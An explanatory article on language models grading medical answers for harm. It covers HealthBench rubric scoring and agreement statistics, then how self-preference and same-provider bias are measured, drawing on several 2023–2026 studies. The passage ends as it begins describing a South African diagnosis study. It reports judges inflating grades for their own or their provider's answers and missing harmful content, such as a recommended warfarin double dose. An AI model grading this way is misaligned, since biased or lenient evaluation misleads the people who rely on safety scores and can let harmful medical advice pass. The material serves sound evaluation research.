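# Language models as judges of medical harm: self-preference and physician review

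## How a language model grades medical harm

Large language models answer health questions for patients and clinicians, and some of their answers could hurt someone. To find out how often, developers and researchers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to grade each answer against a rubric, which consists of written criteria and a scale. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers check the judge's grades against the physician reference, which is the set of grades physicians give to the same answers.

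There are too many answers for physicians to grade alone. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, in billions of messages. Physicians working with the company had reviewed about 700,000 example responses in total. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language model judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison by Croxford and colleagues in which physicians took about ten minutes to grade one AI-written summary of patient records and the judge took 22 seconds. At ten minutes each, a million answers would occupy one physician for about eighty working years, and each new model produces new answers to grade.

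*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and its first systematic test. Six chatbots answered 80 questions on writing, math, coding and similar subjects. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared answers two at a time and chose the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

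The same paper gave the first warnings about using language models as judges. When the researchers showed GPT-4 two near-identical answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list already in them. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias. They also concede that their work "largely neglects safety". The 85% figure measures agreement about which answer people like better, so it is not direct evidence about judging medical harm.

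### One answer, from question to score

Suppose a patient writes, "I forgot my warfarin last night. What should I take today?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it causes bleeding. A model replies that the patient should take two doses today to catch up, tell the clinic, and go to an emergency department if bleeding starts.

The judge needs a rubric to grade medical harm. In HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, every conversation has its own physician-written criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that deducts 8 points from an answer that recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed dose. The table lists it with three invented criteria.

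| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed dose and take today's normal dose | +7 | not met |
| Advises telling the clinic that monitors the treatment | +5 | met |
| Names bleeding as a reason for emergency care | +3 | met |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed dose | −8 | met |

HealthBench's judge checks an answer against such a list one criterion at a time. Each prompt contains the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and the judge returns "met" or "not met". A program then adds the points of the met criteria and divides by the highest total an answer could earn. In this example, the points add up to 5 + 3 − 8 = 0 out of 15, so the answer scores 0. The tested model's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) translated the judge's prompt for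 a Japanese version.

A blank reply would also score 0. If the rubric had two more criteria worth 10 points together and the answer met both, it would score 10 out of 25, or 0.40, even though it still contained the double dose. Because the score combines quality and harm, anyone measuring harm has to examine the penalty criteria separately. Agnoli and colleagues did this for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians' rubric had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

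Many judges also write a reason for each verdict, which lets a person see where the grading went wrong. But the reason is also model output, so it doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary math problems that it could solve when asked separately. One remedy is to put a reference answer in the prompt. In their small test on math questions, GPT-4 accepted incorrect answers in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one, even though it had written the reference itself. Medical evaluations that use a reference answer can get it from clinicians. HealthBench instead includes physicians' knowledge in its grading criteria.

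### Scoring, comparing and ranking

HealthBench scores one answer at a time. Other judges that work this way assign a category or a number, or pass or fail the text. A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This suits questions of preference but works poorly for judging harm, because the judge still picks a winner when both answers recommend a double dose.

Comparisons are also sensitive to the order in which the texts appear. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of German hospital documents. Swapping the order of two discharge summaries reversed 17% to 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Chance-corrected agreement with clinical experts was 0.20 to 0.50 in these comparisons, against 0.62 to 0.87 when the judges scored single summaries of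 reports and nursing notes. The two tasks used different documents, so the format may not explain the whole gap. However, Zheng and colleagues anticipated that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge changes.

To rank many models, researchers either count wins in pairwise comparisons or sort the models by average score. Comparing 18 models in pairs takes 153 comparisons per question, so large medical benchmarks tend to sort by score. A ranking can stay nearly the same even when many individual grades change. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models using HealthBench criteria translated directly into Japanese, then again using criteria adapted to Japanese medical practice. The two rankings were close, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order. Yet 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria flipped, even though the answers were identical.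 Some of that is noise, since the judge also changed 7.3% of its verdicts on criteria that had not been modified.

### What a harm scale records

A harm rubric usually separates how bad the harm could be from how likely it is. It should also separate commission harm, caused by something wrong or dangerous in the answer, from omission harm, caused by leaving out something the patient needed. The warfarin answer is an example of commission harm. A reply about crushing chest pain that discusses indigestion accurately but never mentions an ambulance causes omission harm, and a judge could check every sentence without finding an error.

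Diekmann and colleagues, whose study Genovese and colleagues review, used a scale of this kind. Three experts labeled each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions, with separate entries for the extent of possible harm, its likelihood, incorrect content and missing content. Each entry had two or three levels, and the median label became the reference. The study's five judges matched that reference much less often on missing content than on incorrect content. HealthBench combines all of this into points. Negative criteria, about 30% of the criteria Agnoli and colleagues used, mostly cover errors of commission, and unmet positive criteria cover omissions. The number of points reflects a criterion's importance, but the likelihood of harm is not scored separately.

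Clinicians also find harm hard to grade. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and asked 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, to assess 117 of them. Because judging harm well requires a full patient history, the reviewers decided only whether the error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers of each case agreed 69.2% of the time, even on that simpler question.

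### HealthBench's grader against physicians

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 48,562 distinct criteria. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of physicians on the same answers and criteria, using a measure called macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses macro-F1, explains that it is less sensitive than raw agreement to one verdict being far more common.

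Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 random examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, compared with 0.681 for physicians against one another. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports 0.709 for GPT-4.1 and similar scores for other models, including 0.693 for Kimi-K2 and 0.681 for Qwen3-235B.

GPT-4.1 disagrees with physicians about as much as they disagree among themselves, which is a lot, but this doesn't show that it is as good a judge as a doctor. In the Japanese study, two physicians working independently gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of 911 items. All nine judge configurations that Hisada and colleagues tried agreed with the final physician grades more closely than the two physicians agreed with each other. Their balanced F1 ranged from 0.795 (GPT-6.1-Sol) to 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight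 model), compared with 0.756 between physicians. But a physician-led group had already settled the disagreements in those final grades, so the judges were compared against less noisy grades than the individual physicians were.

A judge can also give a wrong grade by correctly applying a faulty criterion. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one case both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication.

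The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that GPT-4.1 scored the answers, including its own, and that GPT-4.1 and o3, both from OpenAI, outscored physicians. A macro-F1 pooled over all answers can't show whether the judge favored OpenAI's models, because it would be the same whether or not the judge's mistakes tended to benefit them.

OpenAI kept this arrangement in the later version, HealthBench Professional. It released the benchmark in April 2026 alongside a product for medical staff, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a third-party summary, lists 525 tasks, each involving at least three physicians, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On clinical consultations, ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also runs on GPT-5.4, scored 51.0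 and physicians scored 42.7. The new version does address one of the 2023 warnings by deducting points from answers longer than 2,000 characters.

### Agreement when harm is rare

Most medical answers from current models are probably harmless, and that makes agreement figures treacherous. Take 1,000 answers of which physicians consider 20 harmful.

| | Physicians: harmful | Physicians: harmless | Total |
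|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Judge does not flag | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. The judge and the physicians agree on 947 of the 1,000 answers (16 + 931), a raw agreement of 94.7%. A judge that never flagged anything would have a higher raw agreement, 98%, because only 20 of the answers are harmful.

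Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give. The judge flags 6.5% of answers and the physicians flag 2%. If the two were unrelated, both would flag 0.065 × 0.02 = 0.0013 of the answers and both would pass 0.935 × 0.98 = 0.9163, for a chance agreement of 0.9176. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.947 − 0.9176) / (1 − 0.9176) = 0.36

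The judge that never flags gets a kappa of 0, as it should. If the first judge instead grades 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers with the same sensitivity and specificity, raw agreement falls to 87.5% and kappa rises to 0.75, even though the judge is no better. Its kappa was low before because harmless answers were so common that chance alone produced almost all the agreement, which left little room to do better. Diekmann and colleagues saw the same effect with their experts. At least two of the three agreed on 95.8% of the answers, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for several raters, was modest because severe labels were rare.

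For scales with more than two levels, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Under the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings, so on a four-level scale a one-step error gets a ninth of the largest penalty. This is sensible for most purposes, but it means that a judge that repeatedly rates severe harm as "moderate" is penalized very little.

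Sensitivity still needs checking when a study replaces kappa with another chance-corrected statistic. Pakull and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which is more stable than kappa when one label dominates. When judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients, the median AC1 was about 0.84, but sensitivity to clinically harmful content ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 depending on the judge and prompt. The configuration that detected the most harmful content had the lowest AC1, 0.52.

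### Leniency, self-preference and same-provider bias

None of these statistics shows whose answers a judge misgrades. A lenient judge raises every model's scores. *MedPsy* (2026), which introduces a family of small medical models, reports HealthBench scores from three judges. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores throughout and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, but all three ranked the MedPsy models in the same order. So a lenient judge can still rank models, but its scores don't show how often a model does harm.

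*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 favors its own answers when it judges HealthBench responses. The paper used criteria that a panel of models from five families had marked as not met. GPT-5 credited its own answers on these criteria more readily than those of comparable models, by a ratio of 1.26 to 1.52 depending on the model, where 1 means equal treatment. The panel contained no physicians, so models alone set the standard for whether a criterion was met.

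A judge with same-provider bias also favors other models from its own provider. For example, GPT-4.1 would grade GPT-5.5 more generously than its answers deserve while holding Claude to the normal standard. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on HealthBench's mental-health conversations, using three judges. Kimi-K2.6, which is not an OpenAI model, scored highest under every judge, including the reference grader. This is evidence against a bias strong enough to put OpenAI's models first. It doesn't rule out a smaller bias, because the top five models, two of them from OpenAI, scored within two points of one another on a 100-point scale.

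A judge scoring its own answers higher than other judges do is weak evidence of self-preference. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following outside medicine, GPT-OSS-120B gave its own answers 2.8 points more than the average of two other judges. It also gave 3.9 points more to Qwen3.5 4B and 3.0 more to Qwen3 32B, both unrelated models, and 3.4 points less to Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B compressed its scores toward the middle of the scale, which raised the scores of the weaker models in the test, including its own.

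## How self-preference is measured

A model acting as a judge may grade its own answers highly because they are good, because it grades all answers leniently, or because it favors its own. To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate favoritism from both quality and leniency, but several common measures control for only one of the two.

To see how the measures differ, suppose models A, B and C each answer one medical question, and each then grades all three answers out of 10. The answers deserve 8, 6 and 4 points, respectively. Judge A is lenient and adds a point to every grade, judge C is severe and subtracts a point from every grade, and judge B does neither. Judge A has no self-preference, but judges B and C each then add a point to their own answer.

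| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (deserves 8) | **9** | 8 | 7 |
| Answer B (deserves 6) | 7 | **7** | 5 |
| Answer C (deserves 4) | 5 | 4 | **4** |

Bold marks the grades that judges gave their own answers. In symbols:

s(k, i) = q(i) + l(k) + p(k) × [k = i]

Here s(k, i) is the grade that judge k gives to model i's answer, q(i) is the answer's quality, l(k) is the judge's leniency and p(k) is its self-preference. The bracket equals 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. A good measure of self-preference would return 0, +1 and +1 for judges A, B and C.

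### Comparing a judge's own answer with other answers

The simplest measure counts how often a judge prefers its own answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinicians' questions and then rank all eight answers to each. They define the Own-Answer Win Rate as:

win rate of judge j = (comparisons in which j ranks its own answer above a competitor) / (Q × (J − 1))

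Q is the number of questions and J is the number of models. If all answers were equally good and no judge preferred its own, the win rate would be 50%. In the invented example, judge A's win rate is 100% and judge C's is 0%, even though only C prefers its own answers. The same thing happens with real models. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors' answers, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first. Qwen3.5 122B had a win rate of only 30.2%, but it ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did.

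Self-preference can also be measured with scores instead of wins, by subtracting a judge's average score for the other answers from its score for its own. This removes the effect of the judge's leniency, because the same judge gave all the scores, but the result still includes differences in quality between the answers, as it does with wins. Judge A's result is 9 − 6 = +3 and judge C's is 4 − 6 = −2. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticizes earlier work for relying on this measure.

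Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly it can mislead. They used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and had every family judge every pair of families on 194 general prompts, in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. No judge saw text it had written itself, so the study measures same-provider bias. A pairwise verdict hands out one point in total, which means that no judge can be lenient to everyone. That leaves two things to separate: b, the general strength of a family's answers, and γ, the extra support that a judge gives to a particular family. For a judge and its own family, the two possible comparisons work out as:

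own family minus other families, same judge = 4/3 × (b + γ)

own judge minus other judges, same family = 4/3 × γ

The factor 4/3 comes from having four families and doesn't affect the argument. The first comparison contains b, so it makes strong families look biased. Its results correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall ability, with Qwen, the strongest family, at +0.160 and Yi, the weakest, at −0.004. When Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same family, Qwen and Yi both came out at +0.076, and all four families had a positive value. The first comparison had hidden the Yi judge's bias because Yi's answers were weak.

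These values may be too low because the researchers counted a pair as a tie, which contributes no preference, whenever the judge picked a different winner after the order changed. This happened in 55.4% of the pairs. The average bias was 0.067 across all pairs and 0.211 across the consistent pairs alone. But the consistent pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear more often than others, so 0.211 isn't a corrected estimate.

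### Comparing judges on the same answer

If several judges grade one fixed answer, its quality cannot explain why their grades differ. Answer Score Bias uses this. It is the author's own score minus the average score from the outside judges:

score bias of judge j = s(j, j) − average of s(k, j) over all k ≠ j

This measure gives judge A 9 − 7.5 = +1.5, the largest value of the three, even though A has no self-preference. Judge C gets −0.5 because its severity more than cancels the extra point it gave itself. The measure removes the effect of answer quality but not the effect of the judge's leniency. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

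Leniency does cancel when the gaps are averaged over a full panel in which each judge wrote exactly one of the answers. Judge A's leniency enters its own gap once with a plus sign. It also enters each of the other J − 1 gaps with a minus sign and a weight of 1/(J − 1), because A is one of the outside judges there. The minus terms add up to exactly one, so nothing is left:

average score bias = average of p(j)

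In the example, the three gaps average (1.5 + 1 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.67, the same as the average of the three self-preferences, 0, 1 and 1. The eight score biases that Ansari and colleagues report average +0.17 points, which under the simple model above is the panel's average self-preference. The individual values, from −0.75 to +0.67, still mix self-preference with leniency.

The cancellation breaks down easily. If answer C drops out of the example but judge C stays, the gaps for judges A and B average 1.25, while the true average for those judges is 0.5. This happens because judge C's severity still lowers the outside average but no longer enters a gap of its own. The cancellation also requires each judge to be equally lenient to all answers. A judge that squeezes its scores toward the middle, as GPT-OSS-120B did in *ComplexIF*, violates this condition.

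### Ranks instead of scores

Answer Rank Bias makes the same comparison with ranks, where 1 is best:

rank bias of judge j = average rank of j's answer from outside judges − its rank from judge j

Ansari and colleagues' primary measure of self-preference compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks the other judges give it. They chose this measure because ranks don't depend on how a judge uses the scale. Before comparing, they subtracted the effect of an answer's position in the list. A positive value means that the judge placed its own answer closer to first than the others did.

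In the invented example, rank bias is zero for all three judges. They all rank the answers A, B, C, because the answers are two points apart and one extra point doesn't change the order. If answer B had deserved 7.5 instead of 6, the same extra point would have moved it to first place in judge B's ranking. Rank bias therefore depends on how close the scores are. This makes it useful for studying leaderboards but less useful for studying harm, since a judge can rate a severe harm in its own answer as moderate without changing any rank.

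Random ranking can also look like self-preference. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. Without any favoritism, its rank bias would be +2.5 if outside judges ranked that answer seventh and −2.5 if they ranked it second. Random ranking could therefore inflate the measured bias of the two Qwen models in the study, whose answers the panel ranked lowest. If Qwen3.8 27B ranked answers at random on roughly one question in eight and otherwise agreed with the panel, that would be enough to produce its measured bias of +0.32.

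The other judges' biases also affect the measurement. When an outside judge moves its own answer up, it pushes some other answers down, which slightly raises the measured rank bias of the models that wrote them. An outside judge from the same provider as the author model can have the opposite effect. If it shares the author model's preference for its own answer, it also ranks that answer closer to first, which narrows the gap between the outside average and the author model's own ranking and makes the author model look less biased.

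### Removing both quality and leniency

Difference-in-differences starts from the gap between a judge and its peers on the judge's own answer. It then subtracts the average gap between the same judge and its peers on everyone else's answers:

difference-in-differences = (gap on own answer) − (average gap on other answers)

A generally lenient judge rates every model's replies more favorably than its peers do, so subtracting its gap on other models' replies from its gap on its own should remove the leniency. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) applied this method to four models that graded one another's replies to incomplete patient questions. GPT-5.5 judged its own replies appropriate 16 percentage points more often than its peers did. It was also about 5 points more generous to the other models, which left a difference of 11 points.

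In the invented example, judge A's gap on its own answer is +1.5. It gives answer B a 7, while the other two judges average 6, and it gives answer C a 5, while they average 4. Its average gap on those two answers is therefore +1, and subtracting this from +1.5 gives a difference-in-differences of +0.5.

The true value is 0. The error arises because the peers' averages for answers B and C include the inflated grades that judges B and C gave their own answers. This makes judge A look less lenient than it is, so the measure subtracts too little for leniency. Under the simple model, in a panel of J judges, the measure overstates each judge's self-preference by the average self-preference of the other judges divided by J − 1. That is half the average in a panel of three and a seventh of it in a panel of eight.

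The remedy is to exclude the grades judges gave their own answers (the diagonal of the table) and estimate quality and leniency from the rest. Judge C gives answer A one point less than judge B does. Judge B gives answer C 4 points, so an impartial judge C should give it 3. Judge C actually gives it 4, so judge C's self-preference is +1. The same steps give 0 for judge A and +1 for judge B.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
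|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-preference built into the example** | **0** | **+1** | **+1** |
| Own-answer win rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Own score minus the judge's scores for other answers | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Answer Score Bias | +1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Answer Rank Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference-in-differences | +0.5 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Fit to the off-diagonal grades | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The fit needs at least three models. With two, each answer has only one grade from another model, so researchers cannot tell whether a low grade comes from a poor answer or a severe judge. The fit is exact here only because the invented grades contain no noise. Real judges are inconsistent, so researchers need many questions to estimate the same terms.

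A regression estimates all the terms together. Afrasyab's judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no":

log-odds of "appropriate" = a(answering model) + b(judge) + c × [same provider]

The term a accounts for how well each model answers, b for each judge's leniency, and c for any remaining difference when the judge and the answering model share a provider. Afrasyab estimated c at +0.35, so sharing a provider multiplies the odds of a favorable verdict by about 1.4. Using a single c assumes that all four judges are equally biased. Each provider supplied only one model, so c cannot show whether a judge favors its own model or its provider's models in general.

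To test whether chance could have produced this value, Afrasyab reassigned the four judges to the four models in all 24 possible one-to-one pairings and recalculated c for each. Only the real pairing gave a value that extreme, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with four judges, however strong the bias is.

### Adding an independent grade

All the measures so far define an answer's quality by what the panel's judges think of it. *Beyond the Surface* instead takes a "gold" judgment from outside the panel and subtracts it from the judge's score for its own answer. With numerical grades, the result again mixes leniency with self-preference. If physicians graded the three invented answers correctly, at 8, 6 and 4, the subtraction would give +1 for judge A, which is only lenient, and 0 for judge C, which does favor itself.

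Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put the human grade into a regression instead:

judge's score = α + δ(judge) + β(judge) × human score + γ(judge) × [own answer] + λ(provider) × [another model from the same provider] + η(criterion)

The constant α and the term δ account for general leniency, and η allows for criteria on which judges score higher or lower than people. The slope β describes how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones, so if a judge compresses its scores toward the middle, the model fits a lower slope instead of mistaking the compression for self-preference. The coefficients of interest are γ for self-preference and λ for same-provider bias. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

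Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted this statistical model to 5,364 general-purpose answers by nine language models, with three trained annotators per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. A bias of about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale was comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

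The regression works only if people and judges grade answers by the same criteria, apart from authorship. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and its own answers are long, the effect of length will look like self-preference. If its own answers are short, the effect of length can hide real self-preference. In this dataset, adding a term for length barely changed the estimates. Noise in the human grades also makes the regression correct too little for quality, so a model that writes better answers can look like a biased judge.

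Awuni and colleagues used a different human check to test whether judges favored answers from their own model families because those answers were better. Two trained annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 pairs of answers, and the researchers added these verdicts to their regression for the 248 pairs they could match to all four judges. If quality explained the preference, the same-family coefficient should have shrunk, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.48, so they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

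For verdicts with two outcomes, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) borrows a definition from research on fair classifiers called Equal Opportunity. Applied to judges that choose between answers, it gives:

bias = P(judge prefers the answer | own answer, people prefer it) − P(judge prefers the answer | other's answer, people prefer it)

The vertical bar means "given that". The same idea applies to harm: among answers that physicians consider harmful, the judge's sensitivity on its own answers is compared with its sensitivity on other models' answers. A judge that catches 80 of 100 harmful answers by other models but only 60 of 100 of its own has a gap of 20 percentage points. General leniency alone would lower both numbers. If the physicians themselves favor one model's style, though, the measure reflects their bias. The comparison is also unfair if a model's own errors are harder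 for it to recognize than other models' errors.

### Preference or uncertainty

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to distinguish justified self-preference from harmful self-preference, in which a judge favors its own wrong answer. Harmful self-preference persisted particularly where the judge had done poorly on the task itself. But a model that cannot answer a question is also poorly equipped to grade answers to it, so much of this apparent self-preference may be ignorance. If a model wrongly believes that a double dose of warfarin is the right response to a missed one, it will approve the double dose in its own answer and probably in anyone else's.

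Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. Then they replace that answer with one from a different model that also lost to the reference, and record the probability again. The question is just as hard for the judge, but neither answer is its own. Self-preference is the excess:

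excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant excess. A reader of the paper's abstract could take 89.6% for the share that remained, but the text and conclusion make clear that uncertainty explains that share.

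Judges varied widely around the average. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 percentage points above the control. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points above the control. GPT-4 scored below the control when judging news summaries, meaning it judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models'. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference than smaller ones once the control was subtracted.

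The control depends on how closely the substitute answer matches the judge's own in quality, because two answers can both lose to the reference while one is much worse than the other. When Roytburg and colleagues allowed only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, the results held, but with more statistical noise. On subjective tasks, other language models decided which answer was inferior, so their errors could affect the result. None of the datasets was specifically medical, and the judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

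This evidence does not justify cutting a medical study's rank bias by 89.6%. That percentage describes how often judges vote for inferior answers, which a judge choosing at random would do half the time. Rank bias has a different baseline because it compares the judge's ranking of an answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. But it does not control for shared misconceptions. A judge that wrongly believes a double dose is correct would rank its own answer recommending one higher than outside judges do. It would count as biased even if it treated every other answer with the same recommendation the same way.

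### Who is right about the answer

Comparing judges with one another cannot show whether a judge overrates its own answers or the other judges underrate them, even with a larger panel or a better regression. In the invented example, suppose that answer C really deserves 5 points and that judges A and B both grade it one point too low. Judge C then has no self-preference, but every grade in the table stays the same.

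In medicine, the second possibility is realistic. Answer C might warn of a rare drug interaction that models A and B don't know about and so treat as a false alarm. Adding judges with the same gap would make C look even more isolated. A physician can settle the matter by checking the interaction. Ansari and colleagues published their results before completing their blinded physician review, and they acknowledge that a judge may sometimes have preferred its own answer because it was clinically better.

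## Whether judges favor their own provider's medical answers

Three studies from 2026 tested whether judges favor their own provider's medical answers, and their conclusions conflict. Ansari and colleagues, at Stanford, found self-preference in all eight of their judges. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues), led from the University of the Witwatersrand, found none in three judges. Afrasyab, a physician in Sweden, found a moderate same-provider effect in a panel of four. Much of the conflict arises because one study reports positions in a ranking and another reports points on a scale. The results are much closer on a common scale, but they still don't agree.

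### Judges that rank their own answers higher

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted through OpenEvidence, an online platform for clinicians. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question once. Each model then judged all eight answers to a question together, in random order and without model names. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them from best to worst without ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

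On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions closer to first in a list of eight than the other seven judges did. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 1.18 to 1.26. The average position of each model's answers in the table below is calculated from the published win rates and rank biases.

| Model | Position from outside judges | Position from itself | Rank bias | Score bias |
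|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The two OpenAI judges had by far the largest rank biases. Outside judges ranked Sol's answers in the middle of the list, while Sol ranked them near the top. Claude Opus 5's bias is harder to compare. Outside judges already ranked its answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one position. Its rank bias of +0.97 is close to that limit, so it doesn't show how strongly Opus would favor its own answers if they were weaker.

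The choice of judge mattered more than the medical topic. Rank bias ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, but chance could explain that difference. The scoring criteria didn't cause the bias, which still averaged +1.26 when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria.

Most of this measures self-preference, but the study also has evidence on same-provider bias. Judges ranked their provider's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other providers did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this figure mixes the two biases, because one of the two same-provider judges wrote the answer. Combining it with the +1.22 gives a rough separation. Let a be the number of positions by which the author ranks an answer closer to first than the six judges from other providers do, and let s be the same number for the provider's second model:

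(a + s) / 2 = 1.27

a − s/7 = 1.22

The first equation averages the two judges from the provider. The second equation gives the ordinary rank bias, which counts the second model as one of the seven outside judges. Solving them gives a = 1.39 and s = 1.16. This inference relies on two rounded averages and assumes that both weight every model equally. If it holds, the second model shared most of the author's preference, and replacing a judge with another model from the same provider would remove little of the bias.

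The second part of the study used 200 simulated consultations. Each of the eight models played the clinician, and a model from a fifth provider, Mistral, played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias was between +0.53 and +0.62, about half as large as for single questions, with no clear trend by length. Sol's bias fell from +2.94 to an average of +0.89.

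These consultations also show that a judge can keep favoring its own answers even when their quality changes. Qwen3.5 122B had the best conversations after two turns and the worst after eight. Its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive, between +0.38 and +0.62.

The study contains 13,760 judgments, including those from smaller checks without criteria and with the models' names visible. Each model wrote only one answer per question and each judge graded it once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary if repeated. The physician review is also unfinished.

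### Judges that have the correct answer

Rouillard and colleagues used 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Two specialists reviewed each case and agreed on the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) then scored 3,334 sets of diagnoses, using the specialists' conclusions as the correct answer. Models had written 3,034 of these sets, and the treating doctors had written the other 300.

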